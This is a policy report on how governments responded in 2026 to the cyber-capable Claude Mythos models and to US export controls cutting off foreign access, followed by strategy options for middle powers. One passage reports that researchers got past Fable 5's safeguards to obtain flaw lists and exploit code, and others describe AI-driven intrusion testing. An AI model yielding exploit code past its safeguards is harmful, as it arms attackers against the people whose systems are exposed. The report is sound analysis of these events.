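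On 14 July Japan's cabinet revised its seven-month-old national AI policy guidelines. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* reports that the cabinet promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute considerably and warned against relying too heavily on particular countries or companies. The warning came after foreign access to Mythos Preview's successors was cut off in June, so it may have been a response to that as much as to the April announcement.

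### South Korea: an order on day seven

In South Korea, the president's National Security Office acted first. By 14 April it had ordered an emergency response covering the public, private and military sectors, according to DigitalToday. That afternoon the science ministry met telecom operators and large internet platforms, then AI security experts. It also asked the security chiefs of about 30,000 companies to check their defences. The Financial Services Commission, the main financial regulator, held its own emergency meeting with banks and insurers the next day (Jun, 2026, *Korean financial firms brace for AI-driven cyber risks from Mythos*). People familiar with the regulator's talks told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Insurance Journal, that the discussion centred on understanding the situation because so much was still uncertain.

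The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which handles cyber incidents in South Korea, then used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to test a company's live service with the company's consent. The model bypassed the website's login and gained access in about ten minutes, a task that would have taken an expert days by hand, DigitalToday reports. The test found seven flaws, which the company patched within days. One consenting company is too small a sample to show how common such weaknesses are. But the result showed officials that the danger already existed without a public release of Mythos.

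On 13 May the National Security Office met the ministries again and decided to form a joint response team of technical experts to share details of vulnerabilities and act on them immediately. Asia Business Daily's *National Security Office Holds Meeting to Review AI Hacking Threats* lists the Financial Services Commission among the attendees, whereas the consultative group that the office set up in March 2025 had no financial regulator.

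The fullest plan came on 29 May. Lee, reporting for DigitalToday, describes a system in which the National Security Office coordinates warnings while the science ministry and other ministries run situation rooms for the companies they oversee. A centre at KISA would collect information about flaws and patches. About 1,200 companies and institutions whose failure would cause widespread damage, including energy firms, top hospitals and large universities, would have to inspect their systems and install patches, and the ministries would check that they did. Smaller firms would get a web tool to assess their own security.

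Officials had already reviewed 88 publicly disclosed flaws, found two that affected South Korea, and issued a notice about them on 24 May. A notice that identifies the relevant flaws is much more useful to a small company with one security officer than another warning about AI. Under the plan, the government also had a longer-term aim of moving national information security to a system built on South Korean AI, starting in 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats*. As after AlphaGo, the government added an industrial goal to an urgent response, though this time the practical measures came first.

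Meanwhile, the South Korean government was seeking access to the model. Lee Haemin, an opposition member of the National Assembly, pointed out that Britain had access through its institute while South Korea, which hoped to become one of the top three AI powers, had none (Asia Business Daily, *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*). Officials approached Anthropic through KISA and the country's AI Safety Institute. In May, South Korea became the third country to join OpenAI's access programme for governments (Asia Business Daily, *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*).

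South Korea then joined Glasswing in June, through KISA. Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative* reports that SK Telecom, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix joined as well. Samsung and SK hynix had recently invested in Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *Korea joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing for Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Those investments may have helped, but the companies also fit Anthropic's stated reason for choosing partners, which was how much damage a successful attack on their code could do.

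### Lighter responses elsewhere

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published an advisory on 15 April about AI's growing ability to find and exploit flaws, without naming Mythos. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, told financial institutions to look for weaknesses and install patches promptly, and worked with the cyber agency on defences for critical infrastructure. Australia's securities regulator said it expected financial firms to be "on the front foot every day", which restated an existing duty. Insurance Journal published both regulators' replies to Bloomberg's questions. Canadian authorities had begun to assess the risk to their financial system by 17 April, according to Jun.

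The EU's main public achievement was negotiated access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after talks, and that OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Because Mythos was not on general sale, the EU's market rules gave it little leverage, and it had to ask for access much as Japan and South Korea did.

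| Jurisdiction | First public action | Lead body | Evidence relied on | Main instruments | Access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Test results, then letter of 15 April | Technology ministry and its AI Security Institute | Its own tests | Open letter; follow-up from regulators | By mid-April |
| South Korea | Emergency meetings, 14 April | National Security Office and science ministry | Anthropic's announcement; later KISA's test of a public model | Security checks, guidance, new rules for banks, national plan | Early June |
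| Singapore | Advisory, 15 April | Cyber Security Agency | General advances in AI | Advisory; instructions to banks | Unclear |
| Canada | Risk assessment under way by 17 April | Unnamed authorities | Unclear | Assessment | Unclear |
| Australia | Statement to the press, April | Securities regulator | General rise in cyber risk | Reminder of existing duties | Unclear |
| Japan | Meeting with banks, 24 April | Financial Services Agency | Talks with other finance ministries; British tests | Working group, request to banks, Project YATA-Shield | 2 June |
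| EU | Talks with Anthropic, by early June | European Commission | Unclear | Negotiation | Offered by early June |

Countries without access to the model began responding within about a week, and their first steps resembled Britain's. Britain's early access had less effect on its first steps than on how confidently its ministers could describe the danger. Japan acted ten days after South Korea but gave its banks unusually specific instructions.

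### Why finance ministries and bank regulators moved early

Japan's financial regulator started the country's response, and much of the early public activity in Singapore, Australia and Canada concerned banks. In the United States, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell also called in the heads of the big Wall Street banks in April.

Katayama explained at her 24 April press conference that financial firms are closely connected and settle payments in real time, so an attack on one can spread to markets and damage confidence in the rest. She accepted that attacks on manufacturers or delivery companies do serious harm, but said those attacks had not made people doubt the financial system. Jun adds a technical reason: banks run modern applications alongside decades-old software, and South Korean banks depend heavily on foreign products.

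Practical advantages probably mattered as much. A bank regulator already licenses the firms it is worried about and can convene their security chiefs within a day. Finance ministers and central bank governors had also just discussed the subject at international meetings, which Katayama cited when she called in the banks. The US Treasury was also dealing directly with the developers. Bessent told Katayama in May that it had made considerable progress in about two weeks towards agreeing protocols with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the Financial Services Agency's record of her press conference that day. Japan's finance minister therefore had a counterpart who could help with access, while a health minister worried about hospitals would have had no obvious person to call.

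However, relying on finance delayed work on other sectors, including hospitals and water companies, which often have smaller security teams than banks. Japan's banks had received more than three weeks of attention from their regulator by the time ministries adopted the package for all 15 sectors. South Korea avoided some of this delay because its National Security Office involved the whole government in the first week.

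### Was the alarm justified?

Doubts about the threat from Mythos appeared as soon as the British results were published. Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether the model was the fundamental threat Anthropic described, because the institute could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* went further and reported that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks. The evaluation does not support that claim, because the institute had not tested the model on networks with active defenders.

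Some of the experts the South Korean science ministry consulted on 8 May also thought Mythos was overrated, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Responds to 'Mythos Security Shock'*. They still supported countermeasures. Their larger worry was that AI would expose many flaws at once in a country full of old systems that are hard to patch quickly. KISA's test with Opus 4.7 fits their view fairly well, since it made Mythos look less exceptional and the general problem more pressing.

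Anthropic was selling the model's abilities to the same organisations it was warning, and by early June it had announced plans to sell shares to the public, as Chatham House notes. This financial interest is a good reason to want outside checks on its warnings, and several were available within weeks.

Anthropic's partners found 10,000 or more flaws in their own software. On 22 May, Anthropic also reported on a scan of open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had carefully checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were genuine and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. So the model overrated severity fairly often but seldom reported a flaw that didn't exist. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release, more than ten times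 as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous best model two releases earlier.

Governments sometimes repeated these figures without their qualifications. The South Korean plan of 29 May cited more than 16,000 vulnerabilities, apparently the sum of the 6,202 open-source flaws and the partners' 10,000. Most of the 6,202 were still unchecked estimates by the model.

A retest in May answered one objection to the April results, which was that the model had failed one of the institute's two simulated attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed both. Evidence about well-defended systems came in September, when South Korea's financial regulator reviewed its first trial of frontier AI inside financial firms. The models had worked through millions of lines of code within hours, and they found weaknesses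 as well for inexperienced staff as for experts. But *Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the flaws were unlikely to lead straight to an incident, because the firms had other layers of protection. The finding is reassuring about big banks, but the trial included only large firms that had passed a security screening, so it is little evidence about organisations such as small hospitals.

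Disclosures of new flaws rose too. The US standards agency NIST published 35,872 in the first half of 2026, 51.6% more than a year earlier, according to Financial News (2026). The figure counts flaws, not attacks, and half the period came before the Mythos announcement, so it is weak evidence about this model in particular.

The warnings' estimates of how long competitors would take to catch up were, if anything, too long. Katayama suggested in May that China could do so within six months or a year. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, its near-equivalent to Claude Mythos Preview, about ten weeks after Anthropic's statement.

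The sceptics were right that nobody had shown Mythos could bring down a well-run bank, and the evidence up to September gives no reason to think it could have done so easily. Their case was weaker if they concluded that governments should have waited, because Mythos found real flaws faster than software maintainers could fix them. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. Asking companies to patch faster was therefore a good use of the first weeks, whether or not officials agreed with the sceptics.

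### What actually changed defences

Much of what governments announced between April and June was meetings and warnings. It is hard to know what difference these made, but a few measures had traceable effects.

KISA's test led to fixes for seven security holes in one company's service, which is a tiny but certain result. The effect of the 24 May notice is less certain, because it told companies about two flaws that affected them but left the patching to them.

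South Korea's change to its banking rules reached further. Its network separation rule requires financial firms to keep their internal systems separate from the internet, which also prevented them from using cloud-based AI models. On 22 May the Financial Services Commission decided to relax the rule for security work. The commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) explains that 49 large firms could apply and that those accepted would receive a no-action letter, in which the regulator promises not to enforce the rule against them for a year. In return they had to add other protections and report what they found. Without this change, Korean banks with access to a frontier model might have had no lawful way to run it on their own systems.

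The commission also said it would reduce or waive penalties for minor outages caused by urgent patching if firms restored service quickly and protected customers. This addressed security chiefs' incentive to delay patches, since they are blamed at once if a quickly installed patch breaks the payment system but usually face no consequences for waiting. Japan's regulator had seen the same conflict between testing and speed but left banks to balance the two.

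Relaxing network separation was itself risky, because each new outside connection gives attackers another possible way in. The commission limited that risk by admitting about ten firms in the first round and setting an expiry date on the permission. In September it used what it had learned to lower the size requirements, which raised the number of eligible firms to 75. Of the steps governments took in these two months, this one comes closest to a measured response. But it was slow in that the first approvals were due in June or July, two to three months after the announcement, when an open-weight equivalent was only a month or two away.

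Access to Mythos Preview gave Japanese and South Korean organisations a tool they had lacked, but access alone did not fix any flaws. The experience of the first Glasswing partners suggests that the most difficult work comes after the model has listed them.

Japan's request of 22 May is much harder to judge. The nine steps were specific enough to have changed what banks did, and the regulator supervises the banks closely enough to find out whether they did. But the working group's discussions are secret, and outsiders cannot tell how many banks finished the list in a month. Project YATA-Shield is even harder to assess, because much of it consisted of requests and plans for later work. Its audits of government agencies and South Korea's checks on 1,200 companies and institutions should eventually produce better evidence.

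The British letter had the strongest evidence behind it but the weakest means of follow-up, since it set no deadline and did not ask companies to report back. The government could count new Cyber Essentials certificates and Early Warning members, but it would struggle to separate the letter's effect from that of the news coverage. Singapore's advisory and the Australian regulator's statement have the same problem. All three cost so little that even a small effect would have justified them, but none let its government find out whether a particular power company or hospital had installed its patches.

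## What can a government do when access to a leading model is cut off?

Organisations outside the United States lost access to the newest of Anthropic's restricted models soon after they began using them. Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to more countries on 2 June 2026, provided each new member first met its security requirements. Ten days later, the US government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Although AI capability had not changed that day, governments that had spent April and May seeking American help with cyber defence learned that Washington could withdraw it overnight.

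### From release to restoration

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

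After the finding reached the White House, officials held a series of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that one official told Politico export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading with the company. The order arrived at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

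The public evidence for the order is thin. Anthropic later tried the same task on less capable models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but nearly 80 security executives and experts also wrote, in an open letter asking the government to lift the order, that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. The US government's stated worry was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them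 to (S&P Global, 2026).

Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company did this in response to a request, and that such a process should not become the norm. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, Quartz (2026) reports.

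Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over their access to Mythos 5. It is unclear whether they had lost only the upgrade to Mythos 5 or the older Mythos Preview as well. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that its other models would stay available, which should have included Mythos Preview. Yet The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* describes South Korea's part in the programme as halted, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists cyber defenders from partner countries among those the ban covered.

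### How the order worked in law

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department has regularly sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. The company may apply for a licence, but the letter works as a ban until the company gets one.

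Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern.

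The department applied them much more broadly than it had in the past. It treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, even though the model's weights never leave the company's servers. It had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. It also applied the requirement to every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. An American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The court may never have to decide, because the order lasted only 18 days.

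For an allied government, the way the order was issued mattered as much as its content. It came with no notice period and no public text, ten days after the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out. No one published conditions for ending the restriction, whereas Italy's privacy regulator had done so for ChatGPT in 2023. The conditions emerged only when the restriction ended. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Foreign users'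 access therefore depends partly on an agreement that their governments are not party to.

### How six governments replied

The table divides responses into attempts to find out what had happened, attempts to regain access, and promises of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can keep using without another state's consent.

| Government | Fact-finding | Negotiation with Washington | Sovereign AI |
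|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Assessing the consequences by 14 June | Appeal for equal treatment; talks with the White House by 25 June | Package of measures proposed before the order |
| France | None reported | Macron led G7 talks on 17 June | Adoption of a Mistral-based model, announced 16 June |
| Canada | None reported | None reported outside the G7 | Warning from the prime minister; national strategy published in the week of the order |
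| UK | None reported | Request for an exemption within days | Calls from politicians |
| Japan | Sought an explanation; none by 16 June | Raised its concerns directly | Draft AI plan of 19 June |
| South Korea | Checking the facts on 14 June | None reported | Plan for a Korean-built security system, from May |

South Korea and the Commission first tried to establish the facts, which was reasonable because few were public. South Korea could also wait, since its companies in Glasswing were not yet actively using the model. The Commission said measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, added that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, as Newman (2026) reports in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*.

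Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, thought the models' three days on general release might have increased the danger, and this worried her more than losing access, according to the Financial Services Agency. The possible increase in danger was the more urgent question for cyber defence. If the bypass had given hackers new abilities, Japanese banks needed to patch faster, and if it hadn't, the order was probably a mistake. Four days after the order, Katayama still had no official explanation from Washington, even though Japan had better contacts there than most countries. The agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) records that Japan had arranged its access to Mythos with the US Treasury and even agreed on the timing of the announcement.

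British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government lobbied through the weekend for an exemption, but Washington put its chances at zero, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces the "zero chance" remark to one unnamed source in the Telegraph, so it may not have been a formal reply. It also reports that US officials expected any relaxation to apply globally, and the controls did end globally. Britain received no special treatment, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

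The EU had to negotiate with Washington for a model it had only just arranged to get from Anthropic. At the start of June, the company was about to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). It is unclear whether ENISA had begun using the model, because The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the agency both as still in talks and as one of the bodies that lost access.

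Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron led talks at the G7 summit in Evian with other leaders and technology executives on supplying the strongest models through trusted partners. He also called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some regards, according to the Grenada Chronicle. The US government adopted a trusted-partner scheme nine days later but approved only American partners.

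France made the most concrete promise of sovereign AI. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 16 June, four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from Mistral, and that its domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace the American company Palantir. Governments rarely settle such contracts in four days, so France probably used the order as an occasion to announce decisions already under way. The Commission's package and Canada's strategy also predated the order. Japan's draft plan (Cabinet Office, 2026) has a section on strengthening AI development, but it revises a plan from December 2025. Governments presented existing industrial policy as a response to the news, as they had after AlphaGo and DeepSeek. Politicians from Macron's own party to the Dutch far-right leader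 Geert Wilders called for sovereignty, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026).

None of this restored access to the models in June, and allied lobbying probably did not either. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) attributes the reversal mainly to Anthropic's new safeguards, which US officials had checked. It adds that technology executives and investors had complained that the controls gave Chinese developers valuable time. Amodei also met President Trump at the G7 summit, and Trump said afterwards that he no longer saw Anthropic as a security threat. The French hosts may have helped by bringing the two men together, but the outcome seems to have depended mostly on dealings between the US government and American companies.

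### Four ways to reduce the risk

The quickest response is to align more closely with one power, which for US allies is the United States. Japan obtained Mythos within about three weeks of a meeting between finance ministers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national strategies to influence, develop and deploy AI, but accepts that alignment can be the most rational choice for a state with acute security threats or little technical capacity. Such a state gets the best technology without paying to develop it. The drawbacks are mostly political, because a junior partner may have to accept the larger power's standards and has little room to object when that power's priorities change.

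Forethought suggests that a middle power could make the larger power's companies depend on their foreign customers by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, adopting American AI so widely that cutting it off becomes expensive, and buying shares in the developers once they are listed. This has some merit, since an order that discourages foreign customers from building on American AI does cost American companies money. But the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting computers in France could help in negotiations but would not stop Washington from shutting off an American service. The June order supports this warning, since it applied according to the user's nationality, wherever the servers were. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra objects more broadly in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), arguing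 that if Europe bets its industry on integration with American laboratories, it will only become more dependent on them.

A domestic model offers the most control, since no foreign government can order its developer to withdraw it. The French council calls Europe's reliance on American and Chinese models a "first-order vulnerability" and wants governments to reserve part of their public supercomputers for frontier research. India built a modest model in about ten months, drawing on a programme of about $1.25 billion. A frontier model would cost far more, and the country would have to pay again for every generation. Brookings judges that no middle power can match the United States or China alone. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the gap may widen, so a government could spend heavily and still lack the ability it lost. A French bank that had planned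 to look for flaws with Mythos 5 would not get the same results from a weaker French model. Domestic developers also need advanced chips, whose export Washington already controls.

Open-weight models are the cheapest way to keep working after a cut-off, and once an organisation has downloaded one, nobody can withdraw it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the American order, under a licence that allows commercial use and modification. An organisation with suitable hardware could have had it running within days, but others would have needed to buy or rent processors. According to Daiwa Institute of Research, some experts thought GLM-5.2 came close to Mythos at cyber work. That probably overstated its ability, since in CAISI's tests it matched a closed model two months older than Mythos Preview.

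The main objection to relying on open models is that most of the best ones come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. A country that depends on the next release has swapped one foreign supplier for another, though it keeps the models it has already downloaded. American policy may also turn against open release, and the French council points to growing distrust of open models in Washington. Attackers can use the same models, so having one gives a defender no lead.

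Control over a supply-chain chokepoint gives the United States a reason not to cut a country off in the first place. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Samsung and SK hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI processors. Leicht argues in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that ordinary trade gives enough protection while AI remains mainly civilian, but that middle powers also need strategic leverage once states treat it as a security technology. Marks argues in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that the United States and China both depend on parts of the supply chain that others control.

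Creating such a position takes a long and risky investment. Taiwan's lead in chips goes back to decisions in the early 1980s. Using the position can also hurt the country that holds it. If South Korea held back memory, it would hurt its own two largest chipmakers, both of which had invested in Anthropic and joined Glasswing. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a means to retaliate. A halt in shipments would also take months to affect an AI company that already has its processors. None of the six governments appears to have threatened such a halt in June.

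### Carnegie's four scenarios

Which of these is worth paying for depends on how AI develops. In October, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, built four scenarios from two variables. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes these as the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives.

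In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a few build systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has the incentive and the means to restrict access to them. Judging by the names of the other scenarios, Tiered Access has slow progress and a large gap, Transform or Die has fast progress and a small gap, and Adopt for Advantage has slow progress and a small gap. The three researchers propose a different strategy for each world. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous futures. The ratings in the last two columns of the table are not theirs and are based on the evidence from June.

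| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Options that do well | Options that do badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Chokepoints; alignment for countries with something to trade | Domestic and open-weight models |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Alignment; chokepoints; perhaps domestic models, given years to catch up | Open-weight models for the hardest work |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Open-weight models, quickly adopted | A large investment in one domestic model |
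| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Open-weight or domestic models | Political concessions in return for access |

In the two scenarios with a small gap, having the best model matters less than using a good one well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That argument is weakest in Chokepoint World, where a country may have no near-frontier model to adapt.

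The world's current scenario is harder to identify than it looks, because a lag measured in months doesn't show how the speed of progress affects the gap in ability. If capabilities double every four months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in April, a cyber lag of four months leaves an open model with half the leader's ability, and a lag of seven months leaves it with about 30%. If progress sped up and the lag stayed the same, the gap in ability would widen, and the world would move towards Chokepoint World even if open developers did not slow down. Carnegie links the two variables for a different reason, noting that progress that relies on enormous computing power may favour the leading country.

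Access also depends on what the strongest systems are used for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a great power loses little by withholding systems whose value is mainly military. If their value is mainly economic, the leader profits only by spreading them through its own economy and ideally to its allies. Mythos 5 was hard to classify this way because the same skill serves attackers and defenders.

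Winter-Levy and his colleagues claim that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. The second half of that claim is convincing. In Chokepoint World, countries cannot buy a substitute for the best model, but one that supplies something essential gives Washington at least a reason to keep it on the list. Similarly, in Tiered Access, a supplier can bargain for a higher tier.

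The first half of the claim needs qualifying, because a government has less need to bargain when the gap is small and it can download something nearly as good. A chokepoint still brings in revenue and may help in other disputes, but so would any strong export industry. The claim also holds for few countries. The Netherlands and South Korea have chokepoints, but most of the twenty or so middle powers do not and would need a decade or more to build one. The June order still applied to both countries. That is weak evidence against the claim, since neither government seems to have tried to use its leverage and the order ended quickly. Still, it suggests that a chokepoint doesn't protect a country automatically. It can deter officials in Washington only if they think of it when they draft an order, and they issued this one after a series of tense calls about a way around one model's safeguards.

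A country that already has a chokepoint should probably protect it, however it expects AI to develop. Other countries would do better to invest first in the ability to run open models and change suppliers. This costs little, helps in the scenarios with a small gap and gives at least partial protection in the others.

### Preparing for the first week

The June outage was relatively easy to cope with. The two models had gone on sale on 9 June, only three days before they were cut off, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8 for the less than three weeks that the outage lasted. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals had been piloting the model that Washington switched off, but they can't have come to depend on it in three days. A later order could cover a model that hospitals and tax offices have used for a year, or every model from American companies.

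A government can find out beforehand which of its services would stop. The French council wants every organisation to keep an up-to-date risk assessment, and Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer whom Bracy quotes, advises companies to include the loss of AI models in their continuity planning. For a ministry, this starts with an inventory of which services use a model, which version they use, who supplies it and through which cloud provider. The inventory should also cover software suppliers, because a hospital may buy a scheduling system without knowing that it uses an American model. The most useful entry is how long each service could manage without AI. A translation tool can be down for a month, but a system that sorts emergency calls needs either a replacement within minutes or staff who can take over.

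The right fallback depends on how much access is lost. If one model disappears, the simplest replacement is an older one from the same developer, as it was in June. If a whole company becomes unavailable, agencies need a contract with another supplier and software that can switch between the two. If the US government restricts all American developers, only domestic or open-weight models on locally controlled hardware will work. Agencies should test these replacements on their real work before they need them, because a model with similar benchmark scores may handle Japanese medical records or Dutch tax law much worse. They also need to reserve processors in advance, since other organisations in the country will want them at the same time.

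Cyber defenders also need to store their scan results outside the supplier's service, so that they still have the list of flaws if access is cut off. Much of the work after a scan is checking and patching those flaws, which people and older models can continue.

When access is cut off, requesting it back is more urgent than deciding whether to build a national model, which would arrive far too late to help. That decision can wait, because the facts will be clearer in a month. A government can prepare much of the access request in advance. Washington's first exemption went to particular organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, whereas Britain had asked for one covering the whole country. A short list of grid operators, hospitals and banks that had already completed security checks might have had a better chance.

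## How are decisions made in the first days, and why do they go wrong?

In April and again in June 2026, officials had to choose a response before they knew how serious the event was. Crisis researchers have long studied this situation, mostly in disasters, terrorist attacks and financial collapses. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) describes a crisis as a threat to something a community depends on, combined with urgency and deep uncertainty. It puts more weight on how people perceive the threat than on its source, since widespread fear can force a government to act even when there is little to worry about. An AI announcement can therefore start a crisis before anyone has established what the model can do.

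### Five tasks for leaders

In *Managing Crises* (2016), Boin, 't Hart and colleagues divide leaders' work into five tasks: making sense of events, deciding and coordinating, explaining, ending the emergency, and learning.

Making sense of events means working out what is under threat, how badly, and what may happen next. An early mistake can spoil every later step. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators misread a minor fault and gave the correct response for a different problem. When the fault persisted, they repeated that response and made it worse, until someone found the real cause just in time. The equivalent mistake in AI is to treat an open release as a data leak, or a loss of access as an advance. Boin and colleagues think leaders can hardly avoid such errors without a practised routine for gathering information, sharing it and hearing corrections. For an AI jump, that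 routine would have to combine the developer's claims, any outside tests, and what banks and power companies know about their own weaknesses.

Decisions in a crisis often come from lower down than the public imagines. A modern response usually involves a network of organisations, some of which have never worked together, unlike the classic picture of President Kennedy choosing between an air strike, an invasion and a blockade during the Cuban missile crisis. After the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, software suppliers had to write the patches and hospitals had to install them, which no minister could do for them. Orders from the top can backfire in such a network, though persuasion alone is seldom enough. Boin and colleagues advise central officials to hold back while local efforts are working, and to take charge if organisations clash or can't cope.

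Leaders also have to explain what is happening while others give competing accounts. After a jump in AI capability, the developer has usually spoken first, with a prepared announcement and its own figures. A minister with no other information will repeat those figures. It is safer to separate what officials have confirmed from what the company claims, and to tell people what they should do in the meantime.

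A flood ends when the water goes down, but a new AI capability doesn't go away, and competitors soon copy it. A government therefore has to decide when the crisis is over, for example when operators of critical services have installed the urgent patches and ordinary staff can take over. Leaders then have to account for how they handled it. Boin and colleagues note that the burden of proof falls on leaders and that the debate easily turns into a search for culprits. Officials who expect this may choose whatever will be easiest to defend later, which can mean doing too much or putting off a decision.

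Learning is one of the least developed parts of crisis management, according to Boin and colleagues. A finding that ministers ignored warnings is useful to their opponents, so ministers try to steer the review. If a jump in AI capability causes no visible harm, there may be no review, and nobody will know whether the response worked or the danger was never there.

### Why governments overreact

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or symbol that draws attention to a problem. In his account, problems, ready-made policies and politics usually develop separately. A "policy window" opens when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and politicians have a reason to adopt it, all at the same time. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design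 a solution from scratch. Governments therefore tend to use what somebody has already prepared. This helps explain why South Korea responded to AlphaGo, and France to the June export order, partly with plans that were already under way. Such a response can look like an overreaction when the government is using the event to justify an older plan.

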